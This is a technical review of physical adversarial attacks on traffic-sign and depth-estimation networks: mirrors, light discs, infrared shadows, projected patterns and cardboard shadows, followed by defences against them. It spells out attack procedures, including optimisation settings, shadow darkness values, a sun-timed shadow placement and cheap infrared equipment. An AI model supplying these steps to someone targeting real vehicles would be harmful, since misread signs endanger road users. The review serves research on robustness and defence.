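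A line takes eight numbers: two for the centre, one each for the radius, angle and opacity, and three for the colour. A triangle or rectangle takes nine, and a pentagon or hexagon takes ten. RFLA searches for good values with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of random candidates through the space of possible values for up to 200 rounds. Each move combines the candidate's previous direction with pulls towards its own best values, the best candidate so far, and the circle whose shapes have scored best overall. The score is the classifier's confidence in its original label, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the network works internally.

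In digital tests on 1,000 ImageNet-style images and six classifiers, attacks using triangles succeeded 98.0% of the time on average, and those using hexagons 99.5%. On 200 images of stop signs, all the shapes reached a 100% success rate against a small classifier trained on GTSRB. Against one trained on LISA, the success rate rose from 68.5% for triangles to 97.5% for hexagons, possibly because hexagons cover more of the sign.

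These digital patches don't behave quite like light. The program blends a fill colour into the picture at up to 70% opacity, so a dark fill can darken a white sign, which no mirror can do. Limiting the search to white triangles prevents this and still gives a success rate of 95.1%. Purely random white triangles gave 81.5% in the same test, so the swarm search accounts for only a modest part of the success. But a white fill at 70% opacity also raises a black digit's pixel value from 10 to about 180, which nearly hides the digit. Real light brightens black and white paint by the same factor, so the digit stays legible until the camera overexposes.

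The physical test is therefore more informative, though small. Wang and colleagues first measured the colours their plastic sheets produced, so that the simulation would match the equipment. They then printed six images, computed a rectangle for each to attack ResNet50, and lit the prints in eight colours. For each light source, they took 48 photographs from two metres away. Sunlight caused 39 errors out of 48 (81%) and the torch 42 (88%), and the rates were identical for two other classifiers not used in the search. For a stop sign, they show individual successes, such as "speed limit 30" at 99.99% confidence, but give no success rate.

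The RFLA paper compares its attack with the 2022 shadow attack only in words, noting that a shadow offers one triangle in one shade of grey while a mirror offers many shapes and colours. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the mirror is more effective on the same signs.

A mirror has some practical advantages over a projector. A good one reflects about 90% of the sunlight, enough to roughly double the light on a sign in full sun and to make a sign in open shade about five times as bright, though the coloured sheet absorbs some of that light. The patch has the same soft edge as a shadow, so a small hexagonal cut-out ten metres from the sign would produce a patch that looks much like a disc. Wang and colleagues also expect the attack to fail in fog and rain. Passers-by would see the coloured patch and might see the person holding the mirror.

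### Plain discs of light

A disc of white light looks less suspicious than a green hexagon, because windows, headlights and torches produce similar patches by accident. *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied such patches on traffic signs.

They found that changing only the lightness channel, as the shadow attack does, imitates added light poorly because it misses the change in saturation on red paint and the reflections on black paint. A glossy surface reflects some light directly, without the paint filtering it, so a single reflectance value cannot describe the sign.

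Hsiao and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the effect of a patch from pairs of pictures with and without it. For each real sign, they refined the network with a 20-second video of light falling on that sign. The attack then adjusts only the disc's position and, optionally, its radius. It tests small changes to each value and moves in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

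With 120 queries per image, the simulated discs misled four classifiers on 61% to 82% of daytime images and 87% to 99% of night images. "Day" and "night" refer to the average lightness of existing GTSRB and LISA pictures, and the tests excluded pictures of intermediate lightness. With the same number of queries on LISA, discs had a 63% success rate, compared with 30% for triangular patches. This doesn't contradict the RFLA results, since a polygon has more values to adjust and RFLA allowed a much longer search.

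Outdoors, the team lit four working signs on their campus with a round mirror by day and a torch by night. Each light source produced a misclassification of every sign. The torch had the stronger effect. The classifier's confidence that a "general caution" sign meant "right of way at the next intersection" rose from 62% by day to 99% by night. These demonstrations used chosen signs, so they don't show how often a stray reflection would cause an error.

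Adversarial training worked much better here than against laser beams. It cut the success rate of simulated daytime attacks to between 12% and 21%, while three general-purpose defences, including JPEG compression, changed the rate by only a few percentage points.

### Infrared light

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Zimmer and colleagues printed patterns of small squares on transparent film and placed it in front of an infrared lamp, in a box that an attacker could hide behind a bush. When the lamp shines on a sign, the squares cast infrared shadows on it. On camera, the rest of the sign changes colour, most strongly in the red channel, while a passer-by sees an ordinary sign. The equipment costs less than 50 US dollars.

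The search starts with squares in random places and moves some of them in each round, keeping a change only if it brings the classifier closer to the label the attacker wants. The changes start large and get smaller over time. The attacker needs confidence scores from the target or a substitute. In simulation, patterns computed on a simple network also misled larger ones in about 63% of cases.

In the physical tests, the lamp stood two metres from the sign. Outdoors, at about 1,000 lux, all ten patterns designed to get a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign worked when the camera was stationary. From a car driving past at 30 km/h, the same attack succeeded in 84.5% of frames. This is stronger evidence than the single photographs in earlier work, although the sign classifier was a small research model that received cropped images.

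Even with a 12-watt lamp, the patterns remained clearly visible to the camera only up to about 1,100 lux, the level of a dull, overcast day. The attack also fails if the camera has an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues report that many carmakers leave the filter out because it makes the camera perform worse in low light.

They propose a defence that counts the separate shapes in the picture of a sign, since the squares add many edges. On stationary images it reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%. In images taken from a moving car, where the sign is often small, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Adversarial training did worse in their digital tests, lowering the success rate from 95% to 63%.

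### Searching in the real scene

An attacker can test each light pattern on the actual object instead of simulating its effect. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on software that estimates distances from a single camera image. The goal was to make an object vanish from the estimated depth map.

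The program projects a pattern, photographs the scene, measures how far the estimated depths are from those of the empty background, and uses the results to generate the next batch of patterns. The photograph already includes the effects of reflections, camera noise and ambient light, so the attacker does not have to model them. The attacker needs access only to the depth map, not to the network's weights.

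A pattern that made half a locker disappear in simulation had a much weaker effect when the team projected it, but the search in the real scene found one that worked there. Against the small version of Depth Anything V2, a recent depth model, the best pattern reduced the locker's "presence" to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is fully present and 0 is gone.

That search projected and photographed about 54,000 patterns, in 1,700 rounds of 32. The scene was an indoor model at one-twelfth scale, and Kusakabe and colleagues acknowledge that the light was plainly visible. On a street, traffic and daylight would change long before such a search finished.

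### Adding light or blocking it

Added light can rarely match the contrast of a cardboard shadow by day. The board in the earlier example blocks four fifths of the light, so the surroundings are five times as bright as the shadow. To make a patch five times as bright as its surroundings, an attacker has to add four times the existing light. In full sun that means adding 400,000 lux, which takes more than a hundred of the 3,600-lumen projectors aimed at one square metre. Two or three are enough on a dull day, and a torch is enough under a street lamp.

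Blocking light has the opposite problem, because the board needs one strong source to block and there isn't one under thick cloud. Headlights could be that source at night, but the shadow would slide across the sign as the car approached. Headlights are also too weak to wash out a projected pattern. Zimmer and colleagues cite a European rule that limits headlights to about 22 lux on a sign two metres high and nine metres away, and their infrared attack worked as well with headlights on as without.

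A mirror falls between the two because it adds light but, like cardboard, needs direct sun. Its patch of light is also harder to keep in place than a shadow. The sun moves about a quarter of a degree per minute, so in one minute the patch from a fixed mirror ten metres from the sign drifts about four centimetres, while the shadow of a board one metre from the sign moves less than half a centimetre.

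## The 2022 shadow attack on traffic signs and its successors

The shadow attack requires a board, direct sunlight and access to the classifier's confidence scores. The board's shape and position determine which part of the sign is shaded. Zhong and colleagues work out both using a photograph of the sign, then cut the board from cardboard.

### Painting the triangle

The program starts with the photograph and a mask that marks the sign's pixels. It draws a triangle and darkens the part that overlaps the sign. The triangle's corners may lie outside the sign, so the shadow can have more than three sides or cover a whole half of the sign.

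In the overlap, the program multiplies each pixel's L by the shadow coefficient, *k*. With *k* = 0.43, a light grey with an L of 80 on the standard scale from 0 to 100 falls to 34.4. In an ordinary image file, the grey goes from 198 to 81 on the 0-to-255 scale. The light these values represent falls further, to about 14% of its original level, because L is not proportional to light.

Adding a dark digit with an L of 20 gives four pixel values:

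| Part of the sign | In full light | In the simulated shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 198 | 81 |
| Digit | 48 | 25 |

In full light, brightness changes by 150 levels at the edge of the digit. Inside the shadow, that change shrinks to 56, while the shadow's edge creates a change of 117 across the background. The triangular shadow therefore adds a line almost as strong as the outline of a digit and weakens the outlines it covers, which probably explains much of the attack's success.

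A real shadow that left 14% of the light everywhere would put the digit at a level of about 14 instead of 25. The digit would then differ from the background by 67 levels, so the simulation fades digits slightly too much.

The value 0.43 is an average, and *k* varies widely among the SBU photographs. For a physical attack, Zhong and colleagues first cast an arbitrary shadow on the sign and measure *k* there.

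### Searching with a swarm

One way to improve a triangular shadow is to shift each corner slightly, see how the classifier's confidence changes, and move the corner in the direction that helps the attack. Zhong and colleagues tried a standard method of this kind, but it worked badly, probably because corners sit on whole pixels and each pixel is either inside the shadow or outside it. A small shift often leaves the image unchanged, and the next one changes it abruptly.

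They switched to particle swarm optimisation, which the mirror attack also uses. Each particle is a candidate triangle, described by six numbers, two for each corner. In every round, each particle moves by its velocity, which the program updates as follows:

new velocity = *W* × old velocity + *C*₁*r*₁ × (own best − position) + *C*₂*r*₂ × (swarm's best − position)

"Own best" is the triangle that has given the lowest confidence in the correct label of all those the particle has tried so far. "Swarm's best" is the equivalent across all particles. *W* determines how much of the previous movement carries over, *C*₁ and *C*₂ set the strength of the pulls toward these two triangles, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

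For their mirror attack, Wang and colleagues set *W* to about 0.73 and both *C* values to 2.05. Suppose one corner has a horizontal position of 10 and a velocity of 2, its own best position is 12, the swarm's best position is 18, and the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.3. The new velocity is 1.5 + 2.1 + 4.9, or about 8.4, which moves the corner to 18.4. This is slightly past the swarm's best position, and such overshoots let the swarm explore new positions.

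The search stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. If the swarm runs out of rounds first, the program starts again with new random triangles, up to five attempts in all.

An attack with real cardboard also needs expectation over transformation and, once a triangle has caused an error, another search that maximises the average confidence in that particular wrong label. The second search targets a single label because a car might take a majority vote over many frames, and the correct label could still win if the shadow caused a different error in each frame.

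### Results on image files

Zhong and colleagues ran the digital attack on two networks that were already standard targets in sign-attack research, LISA-CNN for US signs and GTSRB-CNN for German ones. They tested twelve values of *k*, six of which appear below. The second column is calculated for the light grey in the example above.

| *k* | Light left on the grey | Success, LISA | Success, GTSRB | Average queries, LISA | Average queries, GTSRB |
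|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 100.00% | 97.37% | 27 | 98 |
| 0.30 | 7% | 99.73% | 95.14% | 38 | 113 |
| 0.43 | 14% | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91 | 127 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 96.04% | 87.15% | 137 | 156 |
| 0.60 | 30% | 88.81% | 80.36% | 196 | 232 |
| 0.70 | 42% | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293 | 343 |

The board in the earlier example leaves 20% of the light, which corresponds to *k* = 0.50, so a fairly ordinary outdoor shadow is dark enough to attack most of these signs. Thin cloud raises *k* and makes the attack harder.

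The very low query counts are averages over successful attacks only, and they leave out the failures, each of which used all five attempts. The low counts also suggest that many different triangles work. On LISA at *k* = 0.20, the swarm needed only 27 queries on average, which left it little time to converge. Zhong and colleagues do not report how often a random triangle succeeds, so it's unclear how much the search contributes. In the mirror attack's digital test, random white triangles already produced most of the effect.

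In a separate run, increasing the number of edges in the shadow from three to nine raised the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 99.59% on LISA and from 90.80% to 97.59% on GTSRB. Zhong and colleagues kept the triangle because it looks more natural and is easier to cut out. Making more attempts per image helped less than adding edges, with a hundred attempts raising the rate only to 99.18% on LISA and 93.22% on GTSRB.

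The published percentages also suggest how many images the rule against dark signs removed. All the success rates on LISA are consistent with a test set of 733 images, while the accuracy on unaltered images is consistent with one of 1,367. If these sizes are right, Zhong and colleagues excluded nearly half of the LISA test images as too dark or already in shadow, and the 98.23% success rate represents 720 of the 733 brighter images.

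### Tests with cardboard and a torch

For the outdoor test, Zhong and colleagues used cardboard to cast the computed shadow on a US speed-limit-25 sign and moved a camera towards it, as if from an approaching car. LISA-CNN, the network for US signs, misclassified all 220 frames. It classified 211 of them (95.91%) as "speed limit 35", so a majority vote across the frames would have produced the same error.

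The indoor test took place in a dark stairwell. A fixed torch on the upper floor lit the signs on the landing, and someone walked up the stairs with the camera. Each of the four videos has 100 frames.

| Limit on the sign | Frames misread, out of 100 | Most frequent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | A limit of 35, in 88 frames |
| 30 | 100 | A limit of 35, in 93 frames |
| 35 | 95 | A limit of 30, in 71 frames |
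| 45 | 100 | "Signal ahead", in 76 frames |

The first three errors change a single digit. In the fourth, the classifier mistakes a white rectangular sign for a warning sign. Warning signs in the United States are yellow diamonds, so a system that also checked shape and colour could reject that result.

A stairwell with one torch should favour the attacker, because there is hardly any ambient light to brighten the shadow and *k* can be lower than outdoors. But the wrong labels were less stable than in the outdoor video, which suggests that results vary considerably between signs or paths of approach. Five signs in two places are too few to measure that variation.

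The tests also did not include other shadows on the same signs. LISA-CNN classifies 99.63% of unaltered test images correctly, so it would very probably have recognised the signs without shadows. But if the shadow of an arbitrary piece of cardboard had caused errors in half the frames, computing the triangle would seem much less important.

### A shadow timed by the sun

The shadow of a fixed board moves with the sun. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this movement to make a shadow harmless for most of the day and harmful at a chosen time, such as the morning rush hour. They tested this "scheduled attack" only on a computer.

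The simulated sign faces south at a latitude of 45 degrees, and the board hangs one metre in front of it. The program calculates the sun's direction at 8:30 in the morning and traces a line towards the sun from each corner of the triangular shadow. The board's corners are where these lines meet its plane. At an equinox, the board would have to hang about 1.8 metres east of its shadow and one metre higher. On a real road, it would need a pole or a tree to hang from, and the cardboard could attract more attention than the shadow.

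The program then drew the shadow for every second from 8:25 to 8:35 on eight German speed-limit signs. All eight attacks worked at the scheduled time and lasted between several dozen seconds and several minutes. In one example, the classifier identified a limit of 30 correctly until 8:28:07. It then classified the sign as 80 for two minutes and as 20 for another 46 seconds before identifying it correctly again.

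At an equinox, this shadow would move sideways at about 1.7 centimetres per minute, because the morning sun strikes a south-facing sign at a shallow angle. It would travel less than five centimetres during the time the classifier misreads the sign. On a sign 60 centimetres wide, that is about two and a half pixels in the 32-by-32 image the classifier receives. The attack therefore leaves little room for error in the position of the board.

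Zhong and colleagues expect the effect to return at the same time on later days if the weather stays similar, but the sun's path changes during the year. Near an equinox, the shadow at 8:30 would move about two centimetres up or down each day, as well as sideways, and within a week its height would be off by about 16 centimetres. Near a solstice, the path hardly changes from day to day, so one board could work for much longer.

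### The classifiers under attack

LISA-CNN has about 0.73 million parameters and GTSRB-CNN about 16.5 million. Zhong and colleagues trained LISA-CNN to sort signs into only 16 classes, several of which are speed limits that differ by one digit.

These two networks seem to be easier to fool than others. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained eight networks, including five general-purpose ones, on both datasets. They used full access to each network to compute grey marks that resemble stickers or dirt. LISA-CNN's design was the easiest to attack and gave the wrong label with the highest confidence. They describe two of the general-purpose networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, as resistant. The study did not test shadows and covered only stop signs and one speed limit, but its results make a high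 attack success rate on LISA-CNN less impressive.

The training images also affect how vulnerable a network is. Pavlitska and colleagues printed the altered stop signs and filmed an approach to each. LISA-CNN, trained on LISA, gave the attacker's chosen label in 100% of the frames. When they trained the same design on GTSRB, the figure fell to 1.71% for inconspicuous marks and 39.14% for conspicuous ones. They suspect the difference is due to LISA's small size, 6,834 images compared with GTSRB's 51,839. All the physical shadow tests used US signs, and therefore LISA-CNN trained on LISA, the most vulnerable combination in these experiments.

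The classifier in the shadow tests also received unusually clean input. In the outdoor test, Zhong and colleagues drew a box around the sign by hand in every frame, then cropped and resized the picture. A car's software has to find the sign itself, and it could miss a shadowed sign or draw a looser box, which would shift the triangular shadow by several pixels in the cropped picture.

The search also requires a manually defined mask for every image, which *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* identifies as a limitation of the original attack. This 2024 paper extends the attack to Street View photographs of real signs, but again targets LISA-CNN.

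Zhong and colleagues call the attack black-box, but it requires the confidence scores of the network it fools. An attacker can't get those scores from a stranger's car, so they would have to design the shadow using a substitute network. Zhong and colleagues do not test whether shadows designed this way also fool the target network.

The 2022 paper acknowledges two further limits. The attack requires a single strong light source, since a second lamp would brighten the shadow, and the attacker can't reliably choose which wrong label the sign gets. A uniformly dark triangle can change the image in relatively few ways, so the search accepts the first error it finds and then stabilises it. For a 25 speed limit sign, that error was 35, which could make a car drive too fast. For another sign, it might be a lower limit or a harmless warning.

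### One shadow for a whole approach

*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) presented a defence based on edge maps within months of the attack's publication. Other researchers tried to make the attack more realistic.

A car's camera photographs a sign many times as the car approaches, but the digital attack of 2022 fits a new triangular shadow to each photograph. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) look for one shadow that works throughout the approach. GTSRB suits this because it contains 1,306 sequences, each with 30 frames of the same sign from decreasing distances. They attacked the 15% of sequences held out from training, about 196. Without shadows, GTSRB-CNN was right 97.3% of the time.

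The shadow is a triangle or quadrilateral that keeps the same shape and darkness in all 30 frames. The program multiplies L by a value between 0.3 and 0.9, then softens the shadow's edge and adds motion blur. The result looks more like a real shadow than the sharp-edged triangles of the 2022 attack.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to find an effective shadow. It starts with random shadows, keeps the better half, combines their corners and darkness values into new candidates, and changes some of these at random. It stops when the classifier misclassifies enough frames.

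The score for each candidate has two parts. The first depends on the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The second depends on the attention map of DINO, a separate vision transformer that the team adapted to traffic signs. The map shows how much weight DINO gives to each part of the picture, and shadows that change it score better. The attacker needs only the classifier's outputs and a copy of DINO, not the classifier's weights.

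The table shows the share of 30-frame sequences in which the attack counted as successful, by how many frames the classifier had to misclassify.

| Misread frames required | Triangle, classifier score only | Triangle, with attention maps | Four sides, classifier score only | Four sides, with attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| 27 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
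| 29 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

With attention maps, the rate ranges from 52.3% for triangles at the strictest threshold to 87.5% for four-sided shapes at the loosest. Seventeen frames is one more than a majority requires. If the car's software reacts to a few correct frames, the bottom row is more relevant, and it shows the attack working on only about half the signs.

The benefit of the attention maps is less certain than the table suggests, because the printed method has an error. The algorithm keeps the candidates with the lowest loss, but the classifier's part of the loss is one minus its confidence in the correct label. That value is lowest when the classifier is most confident in the correct label. If the code matches the formula, the search without attention maps favours shadows that don't fool the classifier, and the comparison exaggerates the maps' benefit.

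The way the shadow changes over time is also doubtful. The program crops every frame to the sign and enlarges it to 128 by 128 pixels, so the sign always fills the picture. It then makes the shadow grow during the sequence, for example from 60% to 100% of its full size, to imitate the camera's approach. But the shadow of a fixed board covers the same part of the sign however close the camera comes, so it should not grow in these cropped pictures. An attacker with a piece of cardboard could not reproduce the simulated sequence, and the team did not test the attack physically.

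### Shadows compared with light patches and obstructions

Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, compared digital shadows with patches of light and simulated objects in front of the sign. They attacked both specialised sign classifiers and general-purpose networks, using two sign datasets, GTSRB and PTSD. All three kinds of change often misled classifiers.

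Networks with a spatial transformer resisted the attacks best, especially those using shadows and light. This component learns to shift, rotate and scale the image before the rest of the network classifies it. It isn't obvious why this should help, since a shadow on the sign moves with the sign.

Pavlitska and colleagues had more mixed results with a similar network. Of the eight networks they tested, it was the most accurate on unaltered GTSRB images and tied for most accurate on LISA. But in digital tests with full access to the network, almost invisible marks could make it misread a stop sign with over 99% confidence. On printed signs, the attack failed completely in three of four cases and succeeded in every frame of the fourth. The advantage Khan and colleagues found may therefore hold for shadows and patches of light without making the network robust in general.

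### Complete detectors and commercial cars

None of these studies tests its attack on a complete system that first finds the sign in a street scene and then reads it, or on a commercial car. No other published shadow attack on traffic signs appears to have been tested on a commercial car either. The closest evidence comes from attacks that use printed patterns.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. It reports that printed signs with computed alterations consistently fooled a car's system in real driving. Altered signs can therefore fool commercial software.

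A broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), found much lower success rates for three published sticker attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. The stickers were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. The team generated them using two substitute networks and drove each car towards the signs on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both with stop signs and the same car model, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

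One reason may be that the cars keep detected signs in memory. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection defeats the attack.

A shadow that changes "25" to "35" is a different case, because the car still detects a sign. The result would depend on which reading the car stores. If it keeps the first, a shadow that works only from a distance could be enough. If later readings replace it, the shadow has to mislead the classifier until the car has almost passed, when the sign is largest and easiest to read. The commercial tests did not examine this because all the stickers were designed to hide signs.

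## Defending sign classifiers against shadows

A defender can retrain the classifier, give it extra information about the sign, or check its output against another source. Researchers have tried all three, and each helps, but the results are hard to compare because some teams refitted the attack to the defended classifier while others reused shadows computed for a different network. A defender can also remove the shadow before classification, but this has its own problems.

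### Retraining on random shadows

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues tested a simple defence alongside their attack. In every round of training, they added a new shadow to each picture, with random corners and a random *k*. They then reran the swarm search on the retrained networks with *k* set to 0.43.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered signs | Robustness | Average queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
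| LISA-CNN | 99.63% before, 99.56% after | 1.73% before, 40.93% after | 91 before, 850 after |
| GTSRB-CNN | 99.00% before, 98.91% after | 9.53% before, 25.57% after | 127 before, 465 after |

The defence reduces accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points and makes the attacker's search four to nine times as long. But the attack still succeeds on 59% of the US signs and 74% of the German ones.

Random shadows are weaker training material than the shadows an attacker would choose. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the standard formula for adversarial training, which has a maximisation inside a minimisation. Applied to shadows, it looks for the network weights that minimise

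the average, over all training images, of the largest loss that any allowed shadow can cause

The loss rises as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. Zhong and colleagues in effect replaced the largest loss with the average loss over random shadows, so a rare but very harmful shadow hardly affects the training.

Suppose that 2% of all triangular shadows fool a classifier on a given sign. An attacker who tries 200 of them at random then has a 98% chance of finding one that works. If retraining cuts the harmful share to 0.2%, that chance falls to 33%, but it rises to 86% with 1,000 tries. A swarm search should need fewer tries, since it uses the results of earlier ones. Training on random shadows can therefore make a classifier ten times less likely to fail under an accidental shadow and still leave it open to an attacker who makes many attempts.

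Worst-case training would be very slow. GTSRB has about 39,000 training images and each successful search takes 127 queries, so one round would take about five million extra runs of the classifier. Later rounds would take more as the network improved. Skipping it was reasonable for a first test, but it means nobody knows how well the full method works against shadows.

### Edge maps and threshold maps

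Wang and colleagues published the first defence designed specifically for this attack in August 2022. They reasoned that people recognise a sign by its outline and the shapes on it, whereas a network may rely on other features that a shadow disturbs. They therefore give the network a black-and-white image of the sign's edges as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, which requires changing only the network's first layer.

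Wang and colleagues tested two ways of making this drawing. One is the Canny edge detector, a method from 1986 that smooths the picture, measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, and keeps the steepest points. They set its two cut-offs to 0.67 and 1.33 times the picture's median value, so a median of 150 gives cut-offs of about 100 and 200. Points above the upper cut-off count as edges, and points between the two count only if they connect to an edge.

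The other is adaptive thresholding, which compares each pixel with its own surroundings. If *s* is the pixel's value and *T* is a weighted average of the three-by-three block around it, the map is

white where *s* > *T*, and black where *s* ≤ *T*

The weights in *T* are largest at the centre. A common choice is 4/16 for the centre, 2/16 for each of the four pixels beside it and 1/16 for each corner. The table applies these weights to the previous section's light grey sign with a dark digit. The edge runs vertically, so all three pixels in a column are equal.

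| Position of the block | Left, centre and right columns | *T* | Centre pixel in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the digit, in full light | 48, 198, 198 | 160.5 | White |
| Beside the digit, in shadow | 25, 81, 81 | 67 | White |
| Beside the shadow's edge, on plain background | 81, 198, 198 | 168.75 | White |
| Plain background | 198, 198, 198 | 198 | Black |

The method produces an identical outline of the digit in sun and in shadow, even though the shadow cuts the brightness step by more than half. But the shadow's edge produces exactly the same white line in the map as the digit's edge, so the network has to learn from training which line is paint.

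Wang and colleagues therefore also train on shadowed pictures. They make four versions of the training set: one with the original pictures, one with random shadows added, one with small rotations, shears and shifts, and one with both kinds of change. They then run the original attack code against the trained networks. The table shows the robustness they report on GTSRB.

| Defence | *k* = 0.20 | *k* = 0.43 | *k* = 0.70 |
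|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63% | 9.53% | 33.27% |
| Random shadows only | 15.89% | 28.38% | 55.30% |
| Threshold map | 73.82% | 76.63% | 78.57% |
| Edge map | 75.41% | 78.02% | 85.46% |

Accuracy on unaltered signs was 98%, a loss of about one point. The edge map was more robust than the threshold map at every shadow darkness tested, although its robustness fell more as the shadow darkened. Wang and colleagues had expected it to do worse than the threshold map in dark shadows because its cut-offs apply to the whole picture. The 28.38% for random shadows is slightly higher than the 25.57% that Zhong and colleagues measured, possibly because of retraining.

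It's unclear how much of the gain of about 50 points over random shadows comes from the extra channel. The rotated and shifted pictures were also new, and neither version of the paper includes a test of the shadow attack on a network with that training and only three channels. The closest test is one by Wang and colleagues using FGSM, a white-box attack that here changed each pixel by less than two levels out of 255. Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement in that test, raising robustness from 37.40% to 85.31%, and adding the edge map raised it to 91.47%.

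One of their comparisons also uses a mislabelled row. For random-shadow training at *k* = 0.43, they list an average of 126 queries per successful attack, compared with 355 for the threshold map and 456 for the edge map. But Zhong and colleagues report 126 for the undefended network, and most of the row matches that network's counts. Attacks on the retrained network took 465 queries, so by this measure neither map was a better defence than random-shadow training.

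### Gradient masking

The edge and threshold maps also interfere with some attacks. White-box attacks usually follow the gradient, the calculated effect of a tiny change to each pixel. Tiny changes leave a black-and-white map the same until a pixel suddenly flips, so the map has no useful gradient. An attack that depends on the gradient can then fail even though the network is no safer, a problem known as gradient masking.

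Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence masks gradients. This masking makes the FGSM result hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain the results against shadows, because the swarm search uses only the classifier's confidence scores. They also cite some robustness (20% to 23%) to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they describe as gradient-free. That attack relies on gradients, so this result can't rule out masking as the source of the robustness either.

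They call the robustness insufficient for critical tasks such as sign recognition, since an attacker still succeeds on 22% of signs. They had planned to test LISA as well, but published shadow results only for GTSRB.

### The claimed certificate

The first version of the paper lists a "certifiable defense" among its contributions. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer. Wang and colleagues tried to connect shadows to this kind of proof by bounding how much a shadow changes any pixel:

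largest change in a pixel ≤ ‖*M*‖ × 100 × (1 − *k*)

The proof, in an appendix to the later version, starts from the fact that L is at most 100, so multiplying L by *k* lowers it by at most 100 × (1 − *k*), or 57 units when *k* is 0.43. The proof then converts LAB values to red, green and blue by multiplying them by a matrix *M*, whose norm ‖*M*‖ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change.

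No such matrix exists, because the conversion from LAB is nonlinear. It adds constants, cubes the results, combines them using a matrix, and applies another curve to get the values in an image file. The printed bound is therefore invalid. Replacing ‖*M*‖ with the steepest slope of the true conversion could repair it, since that slope is finite.

Even a repaired bound would be useless for a certificate. With *k* at 0.43, a white pixel falls from 255 to about 102, a change of 153 levels. A general certificate would have to cover every picture in which each pixel has changed by up to 153 levels. For any photograph, that includes a uniform mid-grey square, because no pixel is more than 128 levels from the middle. To be certified on both a stop sign and a speed limit sign, the classifier would have to label the same grey square both "stop" and "speed limit 25".

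Besides a bound on the attack's size, a certificate needs a proof that the network's answer stays the same within that bound, and neither version gives one. The later version no longer lists a certifiable defence as a contribution. It also reports that FGSM with the calculated bound "completely destroys the image", which is consistent with the calculation above. The claim of certification is therefore unsupported, but the measured robustness doesn't depend on it.

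A real certificate would need to rely on shadows being far more limited than arbitrary changes. A 32-by-32 image has about 178 million triangles with corners on its pixels. Checking them all for one sign and one value of *k* would be slow but possible in principle.

### Earlier photographs of the same sign

A shadow attack can't change photographs of a sign taken in previous years, so *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) uses them to check the sign's current appearance. The car looks up its position, fetches older Google Street View pictures of the sign it is facing, classifies each one, and takes a majority vote that includes the current picture. If the route is known in advance, the car can classify the old pictures before it sets off.

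The test used five US signs: stop, pedestrian crossing, yield, merge and turn right. A painted shadow misled LISA-CNN on every current picture, with 78% to 94% confidence in the wrong label. For each sign, the defence used three older pictures, taken between 2016 and 2022. LISA-CNN classified all 15 older pictures correctly, so the vote was correct for all five signs.

That perfect score provides little evidence about shadows. Three old pictures that agree outvote one new picture, whatever the new one shows, so the experiment measured only whether LISA-CNN can classify old, unaltered photographs. Fifteen correct answers are too few to establish that, because they are consistent with a true error rate of nearly one in five. The test also used good pictures. The automatic download often returned a resolution too low for reliable classification, so some signs needed manual screenshots.

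The same arithmetic causes the defence's worst failure, which can happen without an attacker. If a road authority lowers a limit from 45 to 35, the old photographs outvote the new sign and the car keeps to 45 until enough new photographs replace them. The paper proposes a warning when the current reading disagrees with past ones, but notes that the car can't determine whether the cause is an attack or a new sign. Obeying the lower limit would be the cautious choice, but an attacker could then slow traffic with a shadow that lowers the apparent limit.

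The defence also doesn't work for newly installed signs or in places without street-level photographs, and it assumes that the attacker can't falsify the car's GPS position. It is closer to looking up the sign on a map than to making the classifier more robust, but it can still be useful for a stop sign that has stood at the same junction for years.

The paper also includes a small test of random-shadow training. A retrained LISA-CNN correctly classified two of the five shadowed signs, the stop and yield signs. It gave the other three the same wrong labels as the original network.

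### Training with descriptions in words

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) presents LAMDA, a more recent defence that needs no shadows during training and no extra data on the road. It ties the network's representation of a sign to a description in words, such as "white sign, red border, number 50", which stays true when part of the sign is dark.

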